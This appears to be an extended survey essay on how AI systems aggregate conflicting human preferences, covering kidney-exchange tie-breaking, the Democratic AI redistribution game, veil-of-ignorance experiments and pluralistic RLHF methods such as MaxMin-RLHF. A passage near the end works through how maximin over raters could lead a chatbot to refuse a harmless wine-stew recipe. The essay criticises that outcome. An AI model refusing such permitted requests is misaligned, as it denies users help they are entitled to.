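A developer might try to remove external preferences from the training data, but in the car dilemmas this would remove every answer. The developer would then have to rely on each character's own wish to live. They could count each wish once, which would lead to saving the larger group and ignoring status. That would be impartial, but the impartiality would come from the developer's decision to count every wish equally.

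Filtering would also discard the preferences that support fairness. A respondent who wants cars to ignore sex and one who wants them to spare executives both have preferences about how other people should be treated, which Dworkin calls external preferences. The developer could keep the first and remove the second, but only by applying a view about fairness that does not come from the data. Dworkin did not expect anyone to separate personal from external preferences reliably in politics, and proposed instead giving people rights against decisions that probably rest on external ones. The German rule has a similar effect, because it removes certain distinctions from consideration however many people favour them.

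### Using public priorities only to break ties

Patients who need a kidney often have a relative who is willing to donate one but isn't compatible. Kidney exchange programmes let such pairs swap donors. Suppose Ben's pair could swap with Ann's pair or Cara's, but not both. Either swap produces two transplants, so maximizing the number of transplants doesn't determine which swap to choose.

Freedman and colleagues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2018), used public preferences to break such ties. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe the method, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient, and their answers set a weight for each type. The program finds the plans that match the most patients, then picks the one of these with the highest total weight. Ben gets a kidney either way, so the choice depends on whether Ann's type or Cara's has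 the higher weight. If another plan produced three transplants, the program would choose it regardless of the weights.

This limits the harm from prejudice in the data, which can never reduce the number of transplants. But when patients are tied, the weights decide who gets a kidney. If nine in ten people would choose Ann's type over Cara's, patients like Cara lose every tie with patients like Ann. A lottery that followed the public's answers would give them one chance in ten, and a coin toss would give them one in two.

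Noothigattu and colleagues criticize using these weights to measure social benefit. If 90 per cent of people prefer a young patient to an old one, the young patient's weight is nine times as high, but treating her isn't necessarily nine times as valuable, because almost everyone might think her claim is only slightly stronger.

Who gets a kidney can depend on whether the program adds patients' weights or their Bradley-Terry scores, which are the logarithms of those weights. Suppose three types of patient have weights of 9, 4 and 1. One plan treats a patient of the first type and one of the third, for a total weight of 10. Another treats two patients of the second type, for a total of 8, so a program that adds weights selects the first plan. The corresponding scores are about 2.2, 1.4 and 0. They total 2.2 for the first plan and 2.8 for the second, so a program that adds scores selects the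 second. Both calculations fit the public's answers equally well, because people compared single patients and never said how the claims of two patients add up.

### How stable are these judgements?

Researchers who run surveys like these usually ask each person a question once and assume that she would give the same answer later. To test this, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked the same participants in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney (*On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024). In controversial cases, participants changed their answers between 10 and 18 per cent of the time on average, and they did so more often when they found the decision difficult. Most answers were therefore stable, but they were least stable in the difficult cases, where a program would most need guidance.

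Instability also makes the learned scores hard to interpret. Suppose each person in one group chooses Ann's type 85 per cent of the time. In another group, 85 per cent of people always choose Ann's type and the rest always choose Cara's. The pooled answers look the same, so a reward model gives Ann's type a lead of about 1.7 points in both cases, even though people in the first group are individually unsure and people in the second disagree with each other.

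Asking more questions helps if the model has the right form. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project in which people involved with a food charity in Pittsburgh chose which organizations should receive donations. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their individual models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

Kidney decisions may be harder to model. Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). The participants reasoned in different ways, used shortcuts to simplify hard cases, and sometimes changed their minds or lacked confidence in their answers. A weighted sum can miss this kind of reasoning. For example, someone might ignore age unless the patients are more than twenty years apart, but a model with one weight for age gives every year the same importance. The model could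 still predict most of her choices while misrepresenting which differences between patients matter to her.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted a separate weighted sum to each person's choices in several datasets. In the Moral Machine data, people disagreed about the direction of preferences, with some sparing the characters whom others would sacrifice. In the kidney data, they mostly agreed on direction but differed in how strongly they felt. The Moral Machine result is consistent with the finding by Awad and colleagues that no demographic group reversed an average preference, since individuals can disagree within groups that have similar averages. Some of this disagreement may also be error, because most users answered few questions.

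Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculate how much welfare each person gets from a system's decisions, and show how a developer could guarantee everyone a minimum. They measure welfare by how well the decisions match the person's preferences. This may be reasonable for chatbot users, but the people who answered the kidney and car questions were judging what should happen to others, so their "welfare" consists of external preferences. A guaranteed minimum would keep Carl's opinion from being overridden too often, but it wouldn't help Ben, who needs the kidney.

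## A redistribution rule trained on votes, and principles chosen behind a veil of ignorance

Unlike the people who judged the car and kidney cases, the players in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) stood to gain from their answers. They voted on how to share money they had helped to make, and an AI system learned a rule that would win those votes. The rule favoured players who started with less.

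### The investment game

Four people play a game for ten rounds. In every round, the "head" player receives 10 coins and the three "tail" players each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, an amount that is the same for all three and depends on the group. The experimenters assign these positions at random. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule divides it among the four.

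If the rule splits the fund equally, each coin a player contributes becomes 1.6 coins, of which she gets back 0.4. The group gains but she loses, so each player earns most by free riding, which means keeping her own coins and taking a share of what the others put in.

Koster and colleagues compared three standard rules. The table shows their results for a group where the head player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and each tail player puts in all 4 of his. The fund of 17 coins grows to 27.2.

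| Rule | Divides the fund | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | by coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | by the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule had a drawback when tested with 756 players. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule. They rose under the libertarian rule, but that rule left the starting inequality in place. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tail players learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the tail players were poorer.

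### Training a rule to win votes

To search for a more popular rule, the researchers first built simulated players by training neural networks on records from about 4,000 earlier participants. The networks learned to predict how many coins a person would contribute next, given what everyone had contributed and received so far.

The simulated players also had to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was her payout relative to her endowment, the coins she received each round. The researchers therefore set the probability that a simulated player votes for rule A over rule B at

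$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where $R$ is the player's payout divided by her endowment, summed over the ten rounds. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with relative payouts in place of learned scores.

Another network then learned the rule, which set each player's share of the fund based on all four players' endowments and contributions in the current round. Training adjusted the network to increase the rule's expected votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten every other rule in a simulated tournament. The training goal did not include equality or the position of the worst-off player.

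### How people voted

New groups played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final set of paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival | Vote share of the learned rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2 |
| Libertarian | 60.8 |
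| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5 |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximize their earnings | 57.2 |
| Human referees | 62.4 |

The referees were 61 former players who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They rewarded tail players too little for contributing most of a small endowment. The learned rule's narrow lead over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how many coins players started with. When everyone started with 10 coins, the learned rule won 64.5 per cent of the vote, but when the tail players started with only 2 or 4, it won 47.4 per cent, which is not reliably different from an even split.

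Like its closest rival, the learned rule paid people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, which compensated for a poor start by moving money from the head player to the tail players. Unlike that rival, it paid almost nothing to free riders who contributed less than about half of their coins.

### Where the fairness came from

Some of the rule's fairness came from the network's design, which treated the four players alike regardless of seat. The rule therefore passed the name-swapping test for impartiality before any training.

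The voting formula also favoured poorer players. Suppose every player is equally likely to vote for either of two rules, and one rule then pays out an extra coin. If the coin goes to a tail player with an endowment of 2, her relative payout rises by 0.5 and her probability of voting for that rule rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If it goes to the head player, the probability rises only to 53 per cent. There were also three tail players and one head player, so redistribution helped a system win votes in two ways. The formula described voting in the pilot games fairly well, but it describes people who vote based on their own payouts.

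Surveys of the real voters support this reading. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports that people who thought the learned rule was fairer were more likely to vote for it, but that believing it would benefit them personally predicted their votes far better. The researchers conclude that voting was mostly, though not exclusively, self-interested. Adding measures of inequality and of other players' payouts did not improve their statistical model of the votes. The study therefore shows that preferences can produce a redistributive rule, but it is only weak evidence that they do so because they encode fairness.

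The head player's main protection was her power to stop contributing. The rule trained on earnings-maximizing players paid out mostly to the tail players, who held three of the four votes. In games with real people, the head player soon stopped contributing under this rule, and everyone ended up with less.

### A vote-maximizing rule that exploits a minority

A poor minority has less protection. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara receive 10 coins each and Dan receives 4. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, if all four contribute everything, the fund grows from 34 to 54.4 coins and each player gets 13.6. A second rule divides the fund only among players who started with 10 coins, in proportion to what they put in. Dan has no reason to contribute, so he keeps his 4 coins. The others' 30 coins grow to 48, and each of them gets 16.

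| | Ann, Ben and Cara (each) | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 13.6 | 13.6 | 54.4 |
| Rule that excludes Dan | 16 | 4 | 52 |

The second rule makes the group poorer and Dan much poorer, but it wins by three votes to one. Over ten rounds, the study's formula gives Ann, Ben and Cara each a 97 per cent probability of voting for it. Dan can refuse to contribute, but he holds only 4 of the group's 34 coins. By contrast, the head player holds 10 of 16 coins when the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2. The rule passes the name-swapping test, as does the car that spares executives.

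The goal of winning votes would not have protected Dan, but the study's choice of endowments excluded cases like his. The researchers trained and tested the rule only in groups with one head player and three tail players, whose endowments were equal to each other and no larger than the head player's. None of these groups had a poor minority, although some pilot games that supplied data for the simulated players did, with endowments such as 10, 9, 8 and 3.

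The result also depended on which rival rules the researchers tested. When a group votes on how to divide a fixed sum, any division can lose to another. If four people are dividing 12 coins, for example, three of them would vote to replace an equal division of (3, 3, 3, 3) with (4, 4, 4, 0). Three would then vote to replace that with (5, 5, 0, 2), then (6, 0, 1, 5), then (7, 1, 2, 2), and then the equal division again. Koster and colleagues found no such cycle among the rules in their simulated tournament, but all of those rules paid people according to someone's contributions, and none could exclude a group for being poor. Beating them is evidence that a rule is popular, but not that it is the most popular rule possible.

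Koster and colleagues themselves warn that their method may inherit the "tyranny of the majority" from democratic voting. They say the problem was less acute in their game only because the disadvantaged outnumbered the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. They suggest changing the training goal to protect minorities from majorities, much as laws do. In the earlier version of the paper, they mention combining the votes with hard or soft constraints that encourage fairness or protect particular groups, but they neither recommend nor oppose this.

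They also deny that the study supports government by AI, and say that elected representatives should decide whether to adopt a rule. Saetra (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, objects to the name "Democratic AI" and calls the method essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning. The players chose between two rules that the researchers had supplied, and did not propose rules or argue about them.

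### Redistribution without votes

*HCMD-zero* (2022) presents a more general version of the method, which learns rules that people prefer to the alternatives without assuming that people behave rationally. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), dropped voting. The researchers trained a system to lend coins from a shared pool to four players, who chose how much to pay back. Repayments grew by a fixed rate, and the game ended early if the pool ran out. The system was trained to maximize the players' total earnings over the whole game.

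Lending equal amounts to everyone usually led players to stop repaying, and the pool collapsed. Lending in proportion to past repayments produced more money but shut people out, because a player who repaid nothing received nothing to invest. None of those games ended with all four players still taking part. The trained system earned about 150 per cent more than the proportional rule, with much less inequality. It lent less to people who failed to repay, but only for a while, so that they could return.

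Equality was not part of this system's goal. Sharing widely raised the total because excluded players could not repay anything. The same goal would not have rewarded including a player who could not contribute at all. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this field and describes systems trained to maximize votes, total returns or measures of equality. In one, a simulated tax planner maximized total income multiplied by a measure of equality, so its designers had decided in advance how much weight to give equality.

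### Choosing before knowing one's position

If Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan had voted before learning which of them would receive only 4 coins, each would have had a one in four chance of being that person. The rule that excludes Dan gives an average of 13 coins and a worst result of 4, while the liberal egalitarian rule guarantees each of them 13.6, so all four would have had reason to vote against exclusion.

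The philosopher John Rawls made the veil of ignorance famous. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their class, race, sex, talents, religion or idea of a good life, so nobody could favour a principle because it suited them. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested a limited version of this thought experiment, in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant.

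The five online studies had 2,508 participants in Britain, and the analysis included the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Each member had a separate field, and some fields were denser than others. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The participant anonymously chose the assistant's principle, which was either to collect as many trees as possible by working in the dense fields or to collect trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged". Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, while those behind the veil of ignorance found out afterwards.

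Weidinger and colleagues report that a majority behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for DeepMind, put the share at almost 75 per cent. The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of this choice. With an odds ratio of 2.6, a share of 50 per cent would rise to 72 per cent.

| Study | What was different | Odds ratio |
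|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants harvested trees in a live game | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", with bar charts | no significant effect |

Gabriel and McKee say that the pattern appeared in all five studies, but the fifth is an exception. Its participants could see from the charts who would gain, yet the veil made no clear difference to their choices. The study was small, so it may have missed a modest effect. The word "disadvantaged" may also have produced part of the effect in the other studies. If so, a developer who used a veil to collect preferences would have to worry about wording as much as one who used an ordinary survey.

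### Did people keep their choice?

After the harvest, each participant learned of a new, randomly chosen field and said which principle she would want in another round. The answers are informative for people whose first choice had helped them but would not help them in the new field. Among these people in the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made it knowing their field. Of those who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the others kept their choice. In the fourth and fifth studies, the veil had no significant effect on whether people kept their choice.

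Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that people stand by what they choose behind the veil, but the result could also reflect who chose to help the worst-off in each group. Without the veil, a selfish person who knows she has a sparse field will choose to help the worst-off, then switch when she gets a dense one. Behind the veil, she cannot tell which principle will benefit her, so fewer of the people who choose to help the worst-off do so out of self-interest. The group behind the veil could therefore keep its choice more often even if the veil changed no one's commitment. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping their choice.

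### Why Rawls and Harsanyi disagree

Harsanyi, whose theorem on adding up utilities came up in the kidney case, also used a veil, and did so before Rawls. He gave the person behind it an equal chance of being anyone. If there are $n$ positions, her expected utility is

$$\frac{1}{n}(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n)$$

which is the average utility. A rational person maximizes it, and with a fixed population this is the same as maximizing the sum.

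Rawls denied that people behind the veil could use probabilities. They know nothing about how likely they are to occupy any position, they choose once for their whole lives, and some positions may be intolerable. He thought they should therefore choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule called maximin. Of the three plans for Ann, Ben and Cara in the first section, they would choose plan A (14, 9 and 1) by Harsanyi's reasoning and plan C (6, 5 and 5) by Rawls's.

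Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin is an absurd guide to ordinary decisions. A person who followed it would turn down a good job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. Rawls's defenders can answer that he proposed the rule for a society's basic institutions, not for personal choices like this one. *Justice After Identity* (2026) observes that not knowing one's identity does not by itself establish priority for the worst-off, which requires a further assumption about probabilities or risk.

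### What the experiments can decide

As evidence of what people choose, the harvesting game favours Rawls. But participants could expect an equal chance of getting each field, as they would behind Harsanyi's veil but not Rawls's. Their choice also fits Harsanyi's theory if they disliked risk enough. Suppose the numbers in the three plans are amounts of money. Someone whose utility is the square root of her money gets the highest expected utility from plan B, which pays 10, 7 and 4. Someone far more averse to risk would choose plan C, the maximin choice, while still maximizing expected utility.

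Weidinger and colleagues tried to separate risk from fairness by asking people about their attitude to risk and the reasons for their choice. In the first study, risk attitudes explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and mentions of fairness explained 51.2 per cent. This counts against the view that the choice is only about risk. However, people gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just picked the principle that helps the disadvantaged may naturally describe it as fair.

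In the fourth study, participants knew that no other person would benefit, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off. They may have been protecting themselves or applying a habit of fairness to computer programs. An earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch offers better evidence of concern for others. As Weidinger and colleagues describe it, people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves, a difference that risk to the chooser cannot explain.

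Offering only two principles also leaves out compromises between them. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes experiments in which the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students compare four principles: maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the average, maximizing the average above a guaranteed minimum, and maximizing the average with a limit on inequality. Participants then made paid choices and were randomly assigned an income class. The experiments found support for mixed principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with a high average. Someone who prefers such a mixture might choose to help the worst-off in the harvesting game only because the alternative guarantees those people nothing.

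In life-and-death cases, a veil of ignorance can lead people to maximize the number of lives saved. Huang, Greene and Bazerman found in 2019 that people were more willing to sacrifice one patient to save several after imagining an equal chance of being each patient. This is compatible with the results of the harvesting game. Somebody dies whichever option people choose, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either, whereas saving the larger number improves everyone's chance of survival behind the veil.

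The recent extensions study AI systems as well as people. *Normative Common Ground Replication* adapts Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment to groups of AI agents. This can show which principles the agents choose, but not whether the original findings hold for other people. Even a successful replication with people would not settle the philosophical dispute, since most people choosing a principle does not make it just. Weidinger and colleagues accept this and offer their results as evidence about a method of selecting principles.

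A developer using that method would also find the veil harder to impose outside a game. The experimenters could keep a participant's field secret because they had assigned it, but a rater who compares tax policies already knows her own income. The developer can only ask her to imagine that she doesn't. *Justice After Identity* points out that a wealthy person who reasons behind a veil still has a lifetime of experience as a wealthy person.

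## A reward model trained on people who disagree

Raters who train a chatbot know their own circumstances, and they often disagree. Ordinary RLHF pools their comparisons into one reward model regardless of who made them, and the resulting compromise can serve many raters badly.

### How pooling can choose the wrong answer

Suppose a chatbot can give answer A, B or C to a question. The table shows what each answer is worth to two groups of raters, assuming the numbers are comparable between people.

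| | 60% of raters | 40% of raters | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 2 | **1.28** | **0.8** |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |

C is a good compromise because it has both the highest average value and the highest minimum. The larger group likes it nearly as much as A, and the smaller group gets a lot from it. But suppose each rater always picks the answer she values more. A then beats each of the others in 60 per cent of comparisons, and C beats B in 60 per cent. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. A system that maximizes the score gives everyone A, which is worth nothing to 40 per cent of raters.

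These comparisons don't show how much anyone cares. If the smaller group's utilities were 0, 0.2 and 0.3 instead of 0, 2 and 3, every rater would make the same choices, but A would have the highest average, at 0.6 against 0.56 for C. No method could find the highest average in both cases from the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

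They also find that pooling follows the Borda count, a well-known voting rule, if developers compare all pairs of answers equally often. The reward model then ranks each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, C wins 50 per cent and B wins 40 per cent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but the others may not learn how they could afford college. Pooling works better when disagreement affects every answer in the same random way, because the scores then rank answers by their average utility.

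The Borda count also differs from majority rule in that it can reject an option that beats every other option head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Suppose developers add an answer D, worth 0.5 to the larger group and 1 to the smaller one. Everyone prefers C to D, so C now wins two thirds of its comparisons on average, while A still wins 60 per cent. The reward model now ranks C above A, although nobody has changed her mind about either. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

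### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a training method's distortion. This is the largest ratio, across all possible populations of raters, of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. In the three-answer example, the ratio for always giving A is 1.28 / 0.6, or about 2.1.

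The bounds assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater follows the noisy choice rule, where $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose. Distortion can be worse when $\beta$ is higher, because consistent raters reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

At $\beta = 1$, the larger group, which only slightly prefers A to C, picks A 55 per cent of the time, while the smaller group picks C 88 per cent of the time. C therefore wins 62 per cent of all comparisons with A, and pooling ranks it first. A ranks first only when $\beta$ is above about 8, where the larger group picks A over C more than four times in five.

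The table gives the bounds for large $\beta$ and unlimited data. The last column applies when developers limit how far training can move the model from its earlier behaviour, as they usually do.

| Method | No limit on movement | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each rater makes one comparison | at least about $\beta/2$ | at least about $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
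| RLHF | at least about $\beta$, at most a multiple of $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

With one comparison per rater and $\beta = 10$, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best average. When training limits how far the model can move, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if developers don't sample the two answers in each comparison independently. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF.

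Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers no other policy can beat more than half the time. This gives it the best possible worst case, but it would still choose A if the raters always marked the answer they valued more, because A wins both of its contests. Distortion also measures only the average, so a method with no distortion could still leave some raters with nothing.

### A separate reward model for each group

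Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, separate raters who disagree and then apply maximin to the groups. Their method has three steps:

1. **Group the raters.** An algorithm starts with several reward models and matches raters to the model that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model to its own raters and repeats the process.
2. **Keep one reward model per group.** The final models give separate scores for what each group wants.
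3. **Raise the lowest reward.** The developer trains the language model to maximize the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest.

Chakraborty and colleagues first demonstrated the problem with film reviews. The majority preferred positive text and cared little about length, while the minority preferred short text and was indifferent to sentiment. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it short. They also prove a lower bound on how far such a model falls short of the best one for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks. They report that MaxMin-RLHF outperformed existing methods on GPT-2, a small language model, and on the larger Tulu2-7B.

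Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups, so the film task involved little conflict. The three answers are a harder case. C gives the worse-off group more utility than any other single answer, but a language model can vary its answers, and MaxMin-RLHF compares expected rewards. With the utilities in the table, a model trained this way would give A about 55 per cent of the time and C about 45 per cent, so that each group's expected utility is 0.91. Compared with always giving C, the larger group gains 0.11 and the smaller group loses 1.09.

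The developer also has to set a zero point for each group's scores, and the result depends on where that zero is. A group's choices depend only on the differences between its scores, so −3, −1 and 0 fit the smaller group's choices exactly as well as 0, 2 and 3. With the new numbers, maximin selects B. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a more efficient way to combine preferences, adds that balancing competing rewards can make training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

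A small preprint from August 2026, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, offers controlled evidence that separating raters into groups can help. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20 that preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. One pooled reward model correctly predicted 46.9 per cent of the test comparisons, while separate models for three inferred groups correctly predicted 67.9 per cent. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

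The pooled model did worse than a coin toss, so part of the improvement may reflect a poor baseline. All three groups were the same size, although the preprint calls one the majority and the others minorities, so it doesn't test what happens to a group with fewer raters. Gopinadh and colleagues built the disagreements into the data and did not train a language model on the rewards. They describe the work as diagnostic and limited in scope.

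### Answers in proportion to the raters

A chatbot that answers the same question many times can vary its answer. If 60 per cent of raters like A best and 40 per cent like B best, it could give A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Choosing a rater at random and giving her favourite answer would produce these proportions, but pooled comparisons don't show how many raters like each answer best. The comparisons between A, B and C would have the same results if 40 per cent of raters liked C best and nobody liked B best.

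*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the shares instead. Raters whose favourite is A choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population cannot exceed A's lowest win rate against any other answer. The method computes this upper limit for each answer, then divides it by the sum of the limits. In the example, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so the chatbot would give A about 43 per cent of the time and B and C about 29 per cent each. A and B each get about 71 per cent of their proportional share, and C gets the rest because the data are consistent with some raters liking it best.

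The method satisfies Pareto efficiency, which means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets at least as high a probability. It also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with a population share of $w$ can never push the probability of its favourite above $(1+w)/2$, and the limit is often lower. In the example, the smaller group could raise B from 29 per cent to at most 40 per cent by claiming to like C least. This would reduce the group's expected utility from 1.43 to 1.2, because it would also make A more likely.

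Kim and colleagues tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, and on a 3-billion-parameter language model. The table compares the method with RLHF for the films and with direct preference optimization for the language model. The win rate is how often raters preferred the trained system's choice to a random film or to the original model's answer. The proportionality level is the fraction of its proportional share that a group's favourite received, for the group where that fraction was smallest.

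| Task | Usual method: win rate | Usual method: proportionality | Kim's method: win rate | Kim's method: proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 78% | 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | 86% | 0 | 62% | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise in answers | 77% | 0.13 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Style of answers | 85% | 0.38 | 84% | 0.50 |

Proportionality reduced the win rate a lot for films and colours but very little for expertise and style. In the last two tasks, another language model supplied the comparisons and classified the answers, which made the measurements noisy. The colour preferences were also simulated, so only the film rankings came from real people.

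Proportional alignment counts only people's favourite answers. If it worked perfectly on the three answers, it would give A 60 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C never. The larger group would get 0.6 on average and the smaller group 1.2, although both would do better if the chatbot always gave C. The method is better suited to questions of taste, where a range of answers is valuable in itself, than to decisions where a compromise would serve everyone.

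### Measuring inequality between raters

A reward model can be accurate on average and still predict some people's preferences poorly. Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, calculate the model's error for each person and apply measures that economists use for income. One is the Gini coefficient. If $E_u$ is the error for person $u$, $\bar{E}$ is the average error and there are $n$ people, it is

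$$G = \frac{\sum_{u,v} |E_u - E_v|}{2n^2\bar{E}}$$

It is zero when the model serves everyone equally well. They also use the Kuznets ratio, which here divides the total error for the worst-served fifth of people by the total for the best-served fifth. They use the Atkinson index too, which can give more weight to one end of the distribution.

These measures can improve even when a model gets worse for everyone, a problem known as levelling down. If a model is wrong about three raters 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, the Gini coefficient is 0.22. If the error rates rise to 30, 40 and 50 per cent, it falls to 0.11. Gowaikar and colleagues therefore also report the average error, and they define equality by the error of the worst-served person, in the spirit of maximin.

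For the first dataset, 22 people in Montreal compared street-view images on 35 criteria, such as how inviting a place looked. The Kuznets ratio, a measure of inequality, was only about 1.4, but the models were right about half the time, so they predicted nobody's choices well. Inequality was greater on the criteria that the models predicted best.

The second dataset contained ratings of 100 jokes by 1,000 people whose tastes differed widely. The researchers compared ways of putting the ratings on a common scale before training. Simple rescaling gave an average squared error of 0.26 and a Kuznets ratio of 4.8. Mehestan scaling, which takes everyone's voting patterns into account, reduced the ratio to 2.8 but raised the average error to 0.89. Some of the increase may come from the change of scale. If the errors are comparable, Mehestan scaling left the worst-served person worse off, because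 the gap in error between the best- and worst-served people rose from about 0.8 to 2.2.

Developers can use these measures only if they know who made each comparison. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that several widely used datasets don't include this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial substitute, a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that people disagree or that they judged the answer by different standards.

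They tested this on data in which people had judged some pairs of answers on helpfulness and others on avoiding harm. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful response a higher score on 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Using a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range, which resembles maximin over unknown groups, reduced this to 13 per cent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

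Developers could also collect more answers from people whose preferences they predict poorly. In experiments on simulated people, *Who Should We Listen to More?* used AI-generated labels for 80 per cent of comparisons and their true preferences for the rest. The method gave priority to a chosen group and to people the AI labels represented poorly. It closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in predictive performance between training only on AI labels and training only on true ones.

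### Extreme and exaggerated preferences

Under maximin, the preferences of the worst-off group determine the response, however small that group is. Suppose a user asks for a stew recipe that contains wine. Ninety-nine per cent of raters value the recipe at 10, and the other 1 per cent, who disapprove of alcohol, value it at 0. The majority value a refusal at 2, and the objectors value it at 1. Maximin favours the refusal because its lowest score is 1 rather than 0, although the average is 9.9 with the recipe and about 2 without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

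The strength of this objection depends on what the numbers measure. If the 1 per cent merely dislike other people reading about wine, they have an external preference, which a developer has reason to discount. But if the chatbot gave medical advice that could seriously harm 1 per cent of users, prioritising that group would seem reasonable.

A minimum guarantee is less demanding than maximin. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximizing average welfare subject to such a floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. They applied the method to 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers. Without a floor, some people did worse than they would have with randomly chosen answers. Floors prevented losses beyond a set level, but stricter floors reduced average welfare more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people. In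 the wine example, a floor of 0 would allow the recipe, while a floor of 1 would require the refusal. The objection therefore still applies if the developer sets the floor too high.

Raters can also exaggerate. Suppose a developer collects ratings of A, B and C and trains a chatbot with MaxMin-RLHF. If everyone in the larger group understates the value of every answer by 0.5, the group looks worse off than it is. The chatbot then gives A 77 per cent of the time instead of 55, and the smaller group's expected utility falls from 0.91 to 0.45.

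Ordinary pooling has this problem too. If the smaller group falsely claims to prefer C to B, C's average win rate rises to 70 per cent and C overtakes A. The smaller group then gets an answer it values at 2 instead of 0. The larger group can restore A by falsely claiming to like C least.

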